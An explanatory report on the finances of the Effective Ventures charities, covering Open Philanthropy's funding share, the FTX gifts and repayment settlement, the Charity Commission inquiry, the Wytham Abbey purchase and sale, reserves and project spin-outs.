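# How Effective Ventures was funded: Open Philanthropy, FTX and the annual accounts

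## What is Effective Ventures, and how should its accounts be read?

Effective Ventures is the shared name of two affiliated charities that housed many of the best-known organisations in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. In *EV's Structure and Charitable Status*, Effective Ventures calls the name an umbrella term for two separate legal entities. The British charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), or EV UK, was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until August 2022. The American one, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc., or EV US, is a tax-exempt public charity. EV UK controlled EV US as its sole member from 1 July 2021 to 7 December 2022, and this period causes most of the difficulty in reading the accounts. Both charities now end their financial years on 30 June, so FY22 means the year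 to 30 June 2022.

Projects with their own names, staff and directors did most of the work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which kept the whole charity's former name, runs conferences, an online forum and support for local groups. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice, Giving What We Can recruits people who pledge part of their income to charity, EA Funds makes grants to small or young projects, and Longview Philanthropy advises large donors. Non-Trivial runs an online fellowship for teenagers, and BlueDot Impact builds online courses. EV UK also owned Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford.

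Two projects work directly on artificial intelligence. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches how institutions should handle developing and deploying AI. Forethought began as a broader research group and shifted its main focus during FY24 to the transition to superintelligent AI, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. CEA also did a little AI work that year, helping to start AI safety groups.

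EV UK's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### How a grant reaches a project

In fiscal sponsorship, one charity shares its legal status, bank account, payroll and compliance with projects. A team can then hire people and take tax-deductible gifts without founding its own charity. In *Who we are*, Effective Ventures lists accounting, budgeting, hiring, visas, payroll and office management among its services.

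80,000 Hours, for example, was an EV project until 31 March 2025. It was not a separate legal entity, so a foundation that wanted to support it made the grant to EV UK or EV US and named 80,000 Hours as the purpose. EV UK recorded such a grant as income in a restricted fund named after the project once it was entitled to the money, which could be before the cash arrived. EV UK employed the project's British staff and paid their salaries from the same fund. Any unspent money stayed there for the following year.

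Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* shows that the fund opened FY23 with £1.9m, took in £7.4m and spent £5.2m. CEA also moved £2.0m of its own British money into the fund, with the donor's permission, and an equal sum moved from 80,000 Hours' fund to CEA's in EV US. The swap left each project with the same total, but 80,000 Hours could now pay its British bills for longer. The fund closed the year at £6.1m.

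The sponsor has costs of its own, such as lawyers, auditors and a finance team, and recovers part of them by charging the projects for the central resources they use. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* records certain central charges as a reduction in the project's income, not as an expense, and as income of a general fund called EV Central. A project's income line for a single year is therefore a poor guide to what donors gave it. In FY25, 80,000 Hours had an "income" of minus £18,010 because deductions came to slightly more than the new income that EV UK booked for the project before it left. The project spent £5.1m that year, nearly all of it from the balance it had brought forward.

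### Restricted, designated and general funds

British charity accounts sort money by who controls its use. Restricted funds can be spent only on the purpose the donor set. Unrestricted funds can be spent on anything within the charity's objects. The trustees may set aside part of the unrestricted money for a particular use, as a designated fund, and the rest is the general fund. They can undo a designation at any time, but they cannot lift a donor's restriction on their own authority.

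At the end of FY23, EV UK held £46.9m, of which £28.0m was restricted, £13.5m designated and only £5.4m general. The designated funds were tied up in Wytham Abbey. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* records £17.0m of restricted income for that project. After EV UK bought the building, the trustees considered the donor's wishes met and moved the £15.0m purchase cost out of restricted funds.

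Funds can also be relabelled as restricted without any money moving. Until FY22 EV UK treated the CEA project and the general running of EA Funds as the charity's own core activities, paid for by unrestricted grants. In FY23 it decided that the money for them had over time become restricted to those two projects. This relabelling made up £6.8m of that year's £11.6m in net transfers from unrestricted to restricted funds. EV UK's restricted funds rose from £13.6m to £28.0m in FY23, and nearly half of that rise came from relabelling rather than new gifts.

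### What the filings reveal about donors

Neither country's filings are a good source for a list of donors. EV UK's income note has a single line for donations and grants, split only into restricted and unrestricted. The trustees thank Open Philanthropy by name in their report, but the accounts state how much a named donor gave only where a rule requires it. The relevant rule is related-party disclosure, which requires a charity to report its dealings with trustees, managers and bodies connected to them. Effective Ventures gave a figure for Open Philanthropy in the FY23 accounts because one of EV UK's trustees, Claire Zabel, worked there and had significant influence over some of its funding decisions on EV projects. It gave a figure for the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, because the foundation's chief executive sat on EV UK's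 board. Without these connections, the accounts would probably not have given a figure for either funder.

The rule also depends on the charity applying it properly. Zabel was already a trustee in FY22, yet in that year's accounts Effective Ventures disclosed the FTX Foundation's donations, gave no sum for Open Philanthropy and stated that there were no other related-party transactions. It gave the FY22 figure for Open Philanthropy only in the FY23 accounts, as a comparative.

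American charities file a Form 990, an annual public return to the tax authority. It reports large contributions in a schedule, but a public charity may remove the donors' names from the copy it publishes. The form gives more detail about pay. EV UK reports its higher salaries only in £10,000 bands, without names, while the returns behind ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity filings, list senior staff individually. They show, for example, that in FY24 EV US was paying Owain Evans, a researcher at the AI safety group Truthful AI.

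### EV UK year by year

The table covers EV UK alone, in £ million.

| Year | Income | Spending | Funds at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY21 | 18.6 | 14.1 | 23.4 |
| FY22 | 55.7 | 35.8 | 43.2 |
| FY23 | 62.0 | 58.3 | 46.9 |
| FY24 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| FY25 | 12.1 | 37.5 | 17.8 |

Each year's funds in the table equal the previous year's funds plus income minus spending, within rounding. Spending in FY25 includes an £8.6m write-down of Wytham Abbey, a loss of value rather than a payment.

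The FY22 row uses the FY22 figures from EV UK's FY23 accounts. Income is nearly the same as in the original FY22 accounts, but spending was first reported as £37.5m and later as £35.8m. The later figure is safer because it reconciles the opening and closing funds to the pound, while the earlier figures leave a gap of £1.7m.

### The £140.6m year

The headline totals in the filings give a very different picture. Effective Ventures reported total income of £140.6m in its FY22 accounts and £62.0m in the next year's. A reader comparing the two might conclude that the charity lost more than half of its income in the year FTX collapsed.

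It did not. Because EV UK controlled EV US throughout FY22, it presented consolidated accounts, which combine a parent and its subsidiary as if they were one body. The £140.6m has four parts:

- £55.69m of EV UK's own income;
- £57.27m of income that EV US received during the year;
- £27.82m of net assets that EV US already owned when EV UK took control on 1 July 2021;
- less £0.21m of services that EV US supplied to EV UK free of charge, which consolidation cancels out.

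The sum is exact to the pound. The third part is the most misleading. EV UK gained control of EV US without paying for it, so it recorded everything EV US owned, less its debts, as a £27.8m donation. No donor gave that amount that year. The money was mostly cash and investments that EV US had built up earlier.

For FY23, EV UK went back to reporting on itself alone. On that basis its income rose by 11%, from £55.7m to £62.0m, so the apparent fall is due entirely to the change of scope. A change of scope also exaggerates the previous year's rise. The FY22 income statement shows £140.6m, more than seven times the £18.6m for FY21, but the FY21 figure excludes EV UK's American affiliate. EV UK's own income tripled that year.

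The FY22 document gives two consolidated totals, £138.4m in the trustees' report and £140.6m in the income statement. The trustees' figure is lower because they subtracted a £2.2m unrealised loss on investments.

These accounts were also late. The Charity Commission's filing record for the charity, *Accounts and annual returns*, shows that they arrived on 6 October 2023, 159 days after the deadline. EV UK filed on time for FY21, FY23 and FY24. The auditor, Crowe, did not sign until 24 August, so most of the delay came before the accounts were finished. Crowe charged a £27,000 overrun fee on top of £26,000 for the audit. For almost eleven months after FTX failed, the newest EV UK accounts on the public register covered the year to June 2021, which ended before EV UK had taken control of EV US.

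EV UK returned to single-charity reporting in FY23 and left out EV US's results from 1 July 2022. Crowe held that EV UK should have consolidated those results until 7 December 2022, because it still controlled EV US until then. Crowe therefore qualified its opinion, meaning that it found the accounts gave a true and fair view except on this one point. The qualification casts no doubt on EV UK's own figures for FY23. However, no British group accounts cover EV US from July to early December 2022, the period in which FTX failed, so a reader has to use the American returns for those months.

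### EV US

The figures below, in $ million, are those that ProPublica extracted from EV US's Forms 990. The latest return there is for FY24.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY22 | 75.8 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| FY23 | 75.0 | 65.8 | 43.2 |
| FY24 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 30.7 |

The revenue column agrees well with the British accounts for the one year in which both exist. EV UK's consolidated revenue was £57.3m in its accounts and $75.8m on the American return. This implies a rate of about $1.32 to the pound, close to that year's average.

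EV US's net assets, in the last column, cannbe worked out from its revenue and expenses alone. In FY23 it took in $9.1m more than it spent, yet its net assets fell by $12.9m, an unexplained difference of $22.0m. There is another gap of $12.3m in FY24. Form 990 has a separate section for changes in net assets that are not counted as revenue or expenses, but ProPublica's extract omits it. The extract does show that EV US's liabilities rose from $1.3m to $36.3m during FY23 and fell to $5.1m a year later.

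Converting the dollars and adding the two tables together would count some money twice, because the charities make grants to each other. In FY25 alone, EV UK received £1.1m from EV US and sent it £1.75m, according to Effective Ventures. Comparing the tables side by side is more reliable. Both show a large fall in income in FY24, by 49% at EV UK and 43% at EV US. The year before, when FTX failed, EV UK's income had grown and EV US's had been almost flat. By the end of FY24, Longview and BlueDot had left EV UK to become independent.

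## Who paid for Effective Ventures?

Open Philanthropy gave EV UK £98.8m in the four years to June 2025, which was 61% of the charity's income. Much of the rest came through EA Funds and Giving What We Can, which collect gifts and pass them on to other charities. A small part came from FTX. EV US's donors are harder to identify, although FTX clearly provided a larger share of its income.

The table gives Open Philanthropy's grants to EV UK in £ million, taken from the related-party notes.

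| Year | Open Philanthropy | Total income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY22 | 38.3 | 55.7 | 69% |
| FY23 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 63% |
| FY24 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 45% |
| FY25 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 59% |
| Total | 98.8 | 161.4 | 61% |

Open Philanthropy's grants to EV UK fell by £24.6m in FY24, about four-fifths of the fall in EV UK's total income. Its payments fell more gradually, because EV UK can record a grant as income before the cash arrives. At the end of FY23, Open Philanthropy still owed EV UK £7.7m. Adjusted for the sums owed at the start and end of each year, its payments were roughly £31.5m in FY23, £20.3m in FY24 and £8.9m in FY25.

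Spin-outs also lowered the later figures. GovAI, Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial all left EV UK between November 2024 and April 2025, and grants made to a project after it leaves don't appear in EV UK's accounts. The fall in FY25 is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in the work.

### What some of the grants were for

The largest single grant, the £17.0m EV UK received for Wytham Abbey in FY22, can be matched to Open Philanthropy by arithmetic. EV UK's income from all sources other than Open Philanthropy and FTX was £15.9m that year, so no other donor can have given the whole grant.

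A much smaller grant funded book giveaways. EV UK recorded £164,464 of income from it in FY22, in a restricted fund called "Open Philanthropy", and spent £36,708 that year. In FY23, EV UK reversed nearly all the remaining income. Effective Ventures described the fund as covering projects supported by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer.

Some of the FY23 total went back to Open Philanthropy. EV UK recorded £3,352,129 of income and the same amount of spending for a project called Shared Office London. At the end of the year it owed Open Philanthropy exactly that amount in "grants to be returned", so it almost certainly booked the grant as income and its return as spending. Leaving the grant out lowers Open Philanthropy's share of FY23 income from 63% to 61%.

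### A majority of what?

The share depends heavily on what counts as EV UK's income. A £1,000 donation to a malaria charity through Giving What We Can adds £1,000 to EV UK's income but does not pay for EV's careers advice, conferences or AI research. To show who paid for EV's own projects, the next table (in £ million) leaves out income to the EA Funds and Giving What We Can grantmaking funds.

| Year | Income for regranting | Remaining income | Open Philanthropy's grants as a share of the remainder |
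|---|---|---|---|
| FY22 | 17.1 | 38.6 | 99% |
| FY23 | 15.2 | 46.8 | 83% |
| FY24 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 76% |
| FY25 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 74% |

The percentages in the last column are upper limits because they are calculated as if Open Philanthropy gave nothing to EA Funds. Any gifts it made to EA Funds should be subtracted from its total as well.

The FY22 figure is certainly too high as a measure of who paid for the projects. It leaves only £0.3m for all other sources, but the FTX Foundation alone gave £1.5m that year. So at least £1.2m from FTX, Open Philanthropy or both must have gone into EA Funds.

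Open Philanthropy's share of EV UK's total income in FY25 could instead be higher than 59%. EV UK received £1.1m that year from its American affiliate, EV US, and Effective Ventures did not trace that money back to its original donors. If all of it came from Open Philanthropy, the share would be 67%.

EV UK's trustees wrote in their FY24 report that the charity "remains dependent on one major donor", Open Philanthropy, "for a majority of its funding". This was wrong as a statement about total income, of which Open Philanthropy provided 45%. Excluding only the £8.4m that donors gave through Giving What We Can's platform raises the share to 62%, which would make the statement correct. The trustees did not say which measure they meant.

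They may have reused the previous year's text. The same sentence appears in the reports for FY23, FY24 and FY25, and the FY24 report, which a trustee signed in March 2025, also states that more trustees "are expected in early 2024". The dependence was real in all three years, but the sentence is not good evidence of its size in any one of them.

### Individual donors

In each year's report from FY22 to FY25, the trustees listed "donations from individuals" and grants from Open Philanthropy as the two main sources of income. They gave no total for donations from individuals. The nearest substitute is income for regranting, which fell from £17.1m in FY22 to £2.5m in FY25.

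Donors to EA Funds pick a broad cause, such as animal welfare or the long-term future, and the fund's managers choose the grants, while Giving What We Can's platform lets donors support particular charities and funds that it recommends. EV UK was moving the donation platform from EA Funds to Giving What We Can in FY22 and FY23, which may explain part of the fall in EA Funds' income from £17.1m to £12.3m. Giving What We Can left EV UK on 31 August 2024, which helps explain why its platform brought in only £0.8m in FY25, down from £8.4m the year before.

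Some of these donors were larger givers, and one of EA Funds' aims for FY24 was to attract people who could give between $80,000 and $5m a year. There is also some sign that ordinary British taxpayers gave, since EV UK was waiting for £958,682 in tax refunds at the end of FY24. If all of this was Gift Aid, which adds 25p to each pound a British taxpayer gives, it corresponds to about £3.8m in donations.

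EV UK earned about £238,000 in book royalties over the four years, about 0.15% of its income. The royalties came from *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe The Future*, by its former trustee William MacAskill, and *The Precipice*, by another former trustee, Toby Ord. More than half came in FY23, when *What We Owe The Future* alone earned £119,614.

Gifts of cryptocurrency mattered more, mainly in America. In FY22 EV UK received £286,797 in cryptocurrency and sold it at once. EV US received £6.0m and sold only £0.5m of it immediately. Effective Ventures says EV US's policy was to sell such gifts on receipt unless the donor asked otherwise. Prices then fell, and EV US wrote down its cryptocurrency by £5.2m before the year ended. A gift could therefore be worth far more on the day it arrived than the charity could later spend. EV US also held about £10m in stock-market index funds at the request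 of the donors who gave that money.

### Before FY22

EV UK published no figure for Open Philanthropy's grants before FY22, so the same calculation can't be done for earlier years. Its FY21 income is available by purpose. Of the £18.6m total, EA Funds received £11.6m (62%) and general funds received £6.3m. 80,000 Hours received less than £0.4m in new restricted income and mostly spent money it already held.

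The balances at the start of FY21 suggest that public giving was already important. EV UK held separate pots for more than a dozen outside charities, including £250,338 for the Against Malaria Foundation and £145,624 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections. It also held £131,493 for a donor lottery, in which people pool their gifts and the winner decides where all the money goes. These balances don't rule out large institutional grants, since a foundation could have paid into EA Funds or the general fund without its name appearing in the accounts.

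### Donors to EV US

EV US can withhold donors' names from its public return, so the donors' own filings are a better place to find them. American private foundations must publish lists of the grants they make. A grant that Good Ventures pays directly to EV US should therefore appear in Good Ventures' return, with the amount.

Donor-advised funds make it hard to trace money to its original donor. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, such as Silicon Valley Community Foundation, takes the tax deduction straight away, and later recommends where the money should go. By then the money legally belongs to the sponsor, which reports the grant as its own. A large total under a sponsor's name could come from one billionaire or from many families. It could also come from someone who gives to the recipient charity by another route, so the number of named payers is not a reliable count of independent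 donors.

It is easier to work out what EV US's income was for than where it came from. EV UK published combined figures for both charities for FY22, and later published its own figures for the same year. Subtracting EV UK's figures from the combined ones leaves about £34.1m at EV US for EA Funds, £12.5m for Longview and £5.7m for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students. These sums include some money that EV US already held when the year began, but they show that EV US, like EV UK, took in a great deal of money to pass on to others.

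### What FTX gave and what EV repaid

The FTX Foundation gave EV UK £1,478,708 in FY22 and £2,766,546 in FY23, while the foundation's chief executive was an EV UK trustee. Together the gifts made up 3.6% of EV UK's income in those two years, and Open Philanthropy gave eighteen times as much.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Those who manage a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, including gifts to charities. EV UK therefore put its FTX money in a ring-fenced fund, to which it credited £3.6m in FY23. In November 2023, it settled with the estate and paid £3,340,021 from the fund in return for a release from all possible claims.

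EV UK and EV US paid the FTX estate a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* by Zachary Robinson, then interim chief executive of EV US. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* gives EV UK's part as $4,246,503, so EV US must have received about $22.5m from FTX in 2022 and paid the same amount to the estate.

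FTX was a major donor to EV US but a minor one to EV UK. EV US paid back $22.5m, 84% of the total returned. That equals about 15% of its revenue for FY22 and FY23 combined, and any FTX gifts from 2021 would raise that proportion.

The settlement probably also explains the $22.0m gap in EV US's net assets for FY23. EV UK charged its settlement to FY23, even though it agreed to it after that year ended. If EV US did the same but recorded the charge outside ordinary expenses, the settlement would account for nearly all of the gap.

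EV UK repaid $4,246,503, which was less than the £4,245,254 it had recorded from the FTX Foundation over the two years. The figures are similar only by coincidence, as they are in different currencies. The main reason for the shortfall appears to be that the settlement covered money received in calendar year 2022, while FY22 began in July 2021, so any gifts in the second half of 2021 fell outside it. Exchange rates probably contributed too. EV UK recorded gifts in pounds at the rate on the day, and in autumn 2022 the pound was worth much less than the $1.27 that the settlement figures imply, so dollars received then would have been recorded as more pounds than the same dollars when EV UK booked their return.

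Robinson wrote that all the money for the settlements had either come from FTX or was being used with the original donor's knowledge and support. EV's projects could therefore tell new donors that their gifts would not go to the FTX estate. But that assurance did not cover the other costs of FTX's failure.

### Projects that FTX's failure left short

Four EV UK projects had overspent their funds by the end of FY23, and FTX was behind three of the shortfalls.

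The largest shortfall, £1,403,659, was at the Atlas Fellowship, which EV UK and EV US ran together. EV US had received all of the fellowship's funding, but both charities paid its bills. When FTX failed, EV US ring-fenced the remaining money, and EV UK could not recover what it had already spent. EV UK covered the shortfall from its own unrestricted funds. Atlas became independent during the year.

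Project Solve, another programme for young people, had the same problem on a smaller scale. FTX, its only funder, had paid EV US, while EV UK did the spending. The project closed, and EV UK covered a deficit of £137,524.

The third case was Lakeside, a building in Oxford that EV UK used for accommodation. EV UK had expected FTX to pay for it, but the grant never came, and the project was £133,627 in deficit at the end of FY23. EV UK sold the building after June 2024 for £1.2m, about £0.2m less than its value in the accounts. The magazine *Asterisk* was also in deficit, by £95,118, but only because EV UK had not yet reclaimed its spending from EV US.

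Atlas and Project Solve together cost EV UK £1.54m of unrestricted money, slightly more than the FTX Foundation had given it in FY22. This was possible because the two charities' arrangement let a project raise money in America and spend it in Britain, which worked well until EV US had to freeze the money.

In the FY23 accounts, signed in March 2024, the trustees reported that all the other projects that had relied on FTX had found new donors or cut their plans.

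### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, as a serious incident. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry in December 2022. According to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024), it was concerned about possible conflicts of interest because two EV UK trustees had links to the FTX Foundation. The inquiry examined the risk to the charity's assets, whether the trustees had met their duty to protect them, and how the board managed its relationships with funders.

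The Commission's findings, published in May 2024, were largely favourable. It concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse and had complied with their legal duties. They had ring-fenced the FTX money, taken independent legal advice and kept the two trustees out of every discussion and decision about FTX. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reported that the charity called the two "non-participating" trustees and that both resigned during the inquiry. The Commission took no part in negotiating the settlement, so its report is not a judgement on whether EV UK paid the right amount.

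The Commission's criticism concerned the period before the collapse. It found a "lack of clarity" about whether the two trustees were acting for EV UK or for the FTX Foundation at any given time, and that EV UK had lacked a formal process for identifying conflicts of interest. But it saw "no evidence to suggest that there were any unmanaged conflicts of interest" over the FTX money. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted that passage in its response.

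EV UK had tightened its rules on conflicts of interest by the time the inquiry ended. Its legal team now keeps a register of conflicts, every board meeting opens with a request to declare them, and new trustees must sign a declaration of their interests. Amy Spiller, head of investigations at the Charity Commission, said the charity was "on a surer footing for the future". Two months before the Commission published the inquiry's final report, the trustees had confirmed in their accounts that they meant to spin out every project and eventually close the charity.

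## Where did the money go, and what reserves were left?

EV UK's spending rose from £35.3m in FY24 to £37.5m in FY25, but only because it wrote down the value of Wytham Abbey. Excluding the write-down, spending fell by 18%, to £28.9m, as projects left the charity. The table gives the split in £ million.

| | FY24 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| Direct project costs | 17.3 | 11.1 |
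| Central support | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Wytham Abbey write-down | – | 8.6 |
| Total | 35.3 | 37.5 |

EV UK's direct project costs, which are what it spent on running projects itself, including pay, conferences and marketing, fell by 36%. The average number of staff dropped from 109 to 68. CEA's direct costs barely changed, going from £6.4m to £6.3m. 80,000 Hours' direct costs fell from £4.7m to £3.6m, but the project left after nine months, so its monthly spending rose slightly. Most of the overall drop came from the smaller projects.

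Each project's exact spending is harder to determine because Effective Ventures breaks down the FY25 total both by activity and by fund, and the results don't agree. The breakdown by activity shows all the smaller projects together costing £0.9m before central support, while the breakdown by fund shows GovAI alone spending £1.4m. Some of the smaller projects' costs may appear under CEA, whose activity total is £1.2m higher than the spending from its fund.

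### Why grants appeared to rise

Grants rose by 14% in FY25, but more than half went to successor or affiliated bodies. EV UK gave £4,908,020 to Giving What We Can UK, £1,750,000 to EV US and £305,889 to the newly independent Non-Trivial. Without these three, grants came to £6.5m, 45% less than in FY24. The £6.5m may still include grants to other successor bodies, within a £0.9m line for "Other Effective Altruism organisations".

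The Giving What We Can grant was almost certainly money that donors had already given through its platform. The fund for those donations fell from £6.3m to £0.1m over the year, while the project's fund for running costs spent only £87,368. Giving What We Can UK could then pass the money on to the charities the donors had chosen. Adding up the grants made by both Effective Ventures and Giving What We Can UK would therefore count the money twice.

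The grant to EV US probably came under 80,000 Hours, which worked through both charities. Grants under the 80,000 Hours heading rose from £47,440 to £1.8m that year, and nothing else in the list of recipients explains such a large increase.

The largest ordinary grants in FY25 went to the charity evaluator GiveWell (£766,594), Effective Altruism Germany (£425,084) and the health charity Resolve to Save Lives (£411,302). One of EV UK's trustees, Patrick Gruban, used to co-direct Effective Altruism Germany, and Effective Ventures states that he took no part in decisions on grants to that organisation. The largest ordinary grants in FY24 were £2.1m to Nutrition International and £1.0m to Malaria Consortium.

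Grants to individuals shrank further. According to Effective Ventures, EV UK gave £4.4m to 826 people in FY22 and £0.8m to 224 people in FY25.

### What drove central support costs

Central support cost £2.1m in FY22, £7.5m in FY23, £6.2m in FY24 and £4.4m in FY25.

Professional fees explain much of the rise and fall. They rose from £0.2m in FY22 to £1.9m in FY23, then fell to £1.7m in FY24 and £0.5m in FY25. Effective Ventures doesn't itemise them, but the timing fits the FTX bankruptcy, the settlement and the Charity Commission's inquiry, which ended in May 2024. Over FY23 and FY24, EV UK spent about £3.3m more on fees than it would have at the FY22 level, roughly what it charged to its accounts for the FTX settlement. FTX can't explain all of the increase, since the charity was also growing and, from late 2023, preparing to spin out its projects.

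In FY25 professional fees fell by £1.2m and central salaries by £0.9m, as the support team shrank from 16 people to 12. But rent rose by £0.2m, and EV UK also included in its support costs a £280,674 loss from disposing of fixed assets, mainly the Lakeside building.

EV UK's central support costs have not fallen as fast as its direct project costs. For every £1 of direct project costs, it spent 15p on central support in FY22, 26p in FY23, 36p in FY24 and 40p in FY25. Some of a sponsor's costs hardly depend on how many projects it has. The audit, for example, cost £32,400 in FY24 and £33,000 in FY25.

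### Wytham Abbey

EV UK bought Wytham Abbey on 1 April 2022 for £14,976,340, using the £17.0m restricted grant that can only have come from Open Philanthropy. It spent another £373,023 on the project by the end of June, leaving £1,650,637 of the grant unspent. In its FY22 accounts, Effective Ventures described the project's aim as running educational conferences and giving researchers a place to work together.

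EV UK capitalised the purchase, recording the house as an asset worth what it had paid rather than as spending. Its total funds therefore stayed the same, although it held £15.0m less cash.

Seven groups tried out the venue in its first three months. It then hosted about 30 workshops and conferences in FY23 and about 20 in FY24, half the number planned for that year. The decision to close the project and sell the house came in March 2024. Effective Ventures reported it in one sentence and gave no reason.

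EV UK put the house on the market in summer 2024 at the price it had paid. Valuers then advised a different approach because the market had weakened since 2022, and EV UK cut the guide price sharply. It completed the sale in November 2025 for £6.0m, 60% less than the purchase price. Depreciation had already reduced the house's value in the accounts by about £0.4m. EV UK recorded the rest of the drop, £8,593,798, in FY25 as an impairment, the write-down a charity makes when an asset is worth less than its recorded value.

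EV UK spent the cash behind this loss in 2022. The grant was restricted to Wytham Abbey, so the charity could not have used it for careers advice or AI research. The direct cost to the rest of the charity was much smaller. Over FY24 and FY25, EV UK moved £296,816 of general funds into the project, and GovAI and Longview contributed another £18,750.

The lower price left EV UK with £9.0m less to use than the house had cost. Since FY22 the trustees had treated the house as unrestricted, so they could use the sale money for any of the charity's purposes unless they had agreed otherwise with the donor. Effective Ventures reported the completed sale in the FY25 accounts, which a trustee signed in January 2026, but did not disclose who would receive the £6.0m.

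Running the project cost about £3.4m over the four years, excluding depreciation. Adding the fall in the building's price brings the total to roughly £12.4m, or more than £200,000 per event, before subtracting any income from the venue.

### Three measures of reserves

At the end of FY25, EV UK could be described as having £17.8m, £11.7m or almost nothing. All three descriptions were accurate.

EV UK's total funds were £17,808,025. Of this, £6.1m was fixed assets, nearly all of which was Wytham Abbey. EV UK could not use that money for salaries until it sold the assets. The other £11.7m was net current assets, meaning cash and money owed to the charity, less its short-term debts. Donors had restricted £11,671,844 of that to particular projects, which left about £60,000 for the trustees to spend as they chose.

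EV UK reported free reserves of £62,563 for FY25, enough to cover about five days of that year's support costs. It calculated this figure by subtracting the designated fund for Wytham Abbey from unrestricted funds. In earlier years it had subtracted fixed assets instead, which would give £63,624 for FY25. Subtracting both the Wytham Abbey fund and the charity's other fixed assets, as its written definition requires, gives a deficit of about £10,000.

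The next table shows the three measures in £ million over four years, and the trustees' estimate of how long net current assets would last.

| | FY22 | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total funds | 43.2 | 46.9 | 43.3 | 17.8 |
| Net current assets | 25.4 | 29.6 | 26.5 | 11.7 |
| Months of operating costs | 6 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Free reserves | 11.8 | 1.6 | −1.3 | 0.1 |

EV UK's policy is to hold net current assets worth at least six months of future operating costs. Its net current assets fell by more than half in FY25, to £11.7m, but its position on this test improved because most projects had gone and the trustees expected lower costs. At EV UK's actual FY25 spending, excluding the write-down, £11.7m would last just under five months. Using expected costs is more sensible for a shrinking charity, but the test still counts restricted money as a reserve. CEA and EA Funds accounted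 for £10.0m of the restricted balance, and EV UK could not use CEA's money to rescue another project without the donor's consent.

In FY23 the trustees also set a target of holding at least three months of central costs in free reserves, but they left it out of the reserves policies they published for FY24 and FY25. Three months of support costs in FY25 came to £1.1m, about 18 times EV UK's free reserves.

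### Why free reserves disappeared

Most of the fall from £11.8m to £1.6m in FY23 came from relabelling £6.8m of CEA and EA Funds money as restricted. Another £3.3m left unrestricted funds when CEA passed British money to 80,000 Hours and Forethought in exchange for equal sums in EV US. The only real loss was the £1.5m that EV UK used to cover the deficits of the Atlas Fellowship and Project Solve. These three amounts add up to more than the fall because EV UK also had a small surplus on its unrestricted funds and its fixed assets lost value through depreciation.

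In its original FY22 accounts, Effective Ventures reported free reserves of £25.9m, but that figure includes EV US. Comparing it with the £1.6m for FY23 makes the fall in reserves look more than twice as large as it was.

The drop into deficit in FY24 was more serious. EV UK's general fund took in £1.4m and spent £6.1m. In the previous year's accounts, the trustees had said that the charity didn't need continuing unrestricted income because it charged its central costs to the projects. In FY24 it evidently didn't recover enough from the projects to cover those costs, and it used most of the general fund to make up the difference.

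The trustees called the £1.3m deficit temporary because EV UK was selling buildings that it valued at £16.2m. The deficit did prove temporary, but Lakeside and Wytham Abbey sold for £7.2m in total, less than half their value in the accounts. EV UK raised £1.28m from selling fixed assets in FY25, nearly all of it from Lakeside. That was about £50,000 less than the deficit, but reported free reserves improved by £1.40m over the year, just enough to take them above zero. The impairment of Wytham Abbey did not affect free reserves because it reduced unrestricted funds and fixed assets by the same amount.

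The last of EV UK's ring-fenced FTX money may also have helped its reserves. After the settlement, £274,451 remained in the ring-fenced fund. In FY25 EV UK emptied the fund by recording negative income of exactly that amount, which is also how it records central charges to projects. If the money went to the general fund, free reserves would have stayed below zero without it.

### The spin-outs

In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn every sponsored project into an independent body and take on no new ones. They expected this to take one to two years, after which EV UK would wind down. Most projects had left by April 2025.

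| Project | Spin-out from EV UK completed |
|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | 29 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |

EA Funds took a different route and arranged to merge with CEA from 1 July 2025.

Since FY23, EV UK has no longer prepared its accounts on a going-concern basis, the usual assumption that an organisation will carry on operating. It made the change because it planned to close. A charity can also do this because it is running out of money, but the trustees still described EV UK's finances as satisfactory. Effective Ventures said in its FY24 accounts that the change had not affected how it recorded or measured anything, so readers can compare the figures with those of earlier years.

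Spin-outs reduce EV UK's income even if every donor keeps giving. Suppose a foundation gives 80,000 Hours £1m a year. Before April 2025, it would have paid the money to EV UK, which would have counted it as income. Now it can pay the new 80,000 Hours charity directly. The project has the same budget, but EV UK's income is £1m lower.

The seven projects in the table brought EV UK £16.5m of income in FY24 and £1.3m in FY25, after central charges. That drop equals 77% of the fall in EV UK's total income. Only the new bodies' accounts can show whether donors kept supporting the projects after they left.

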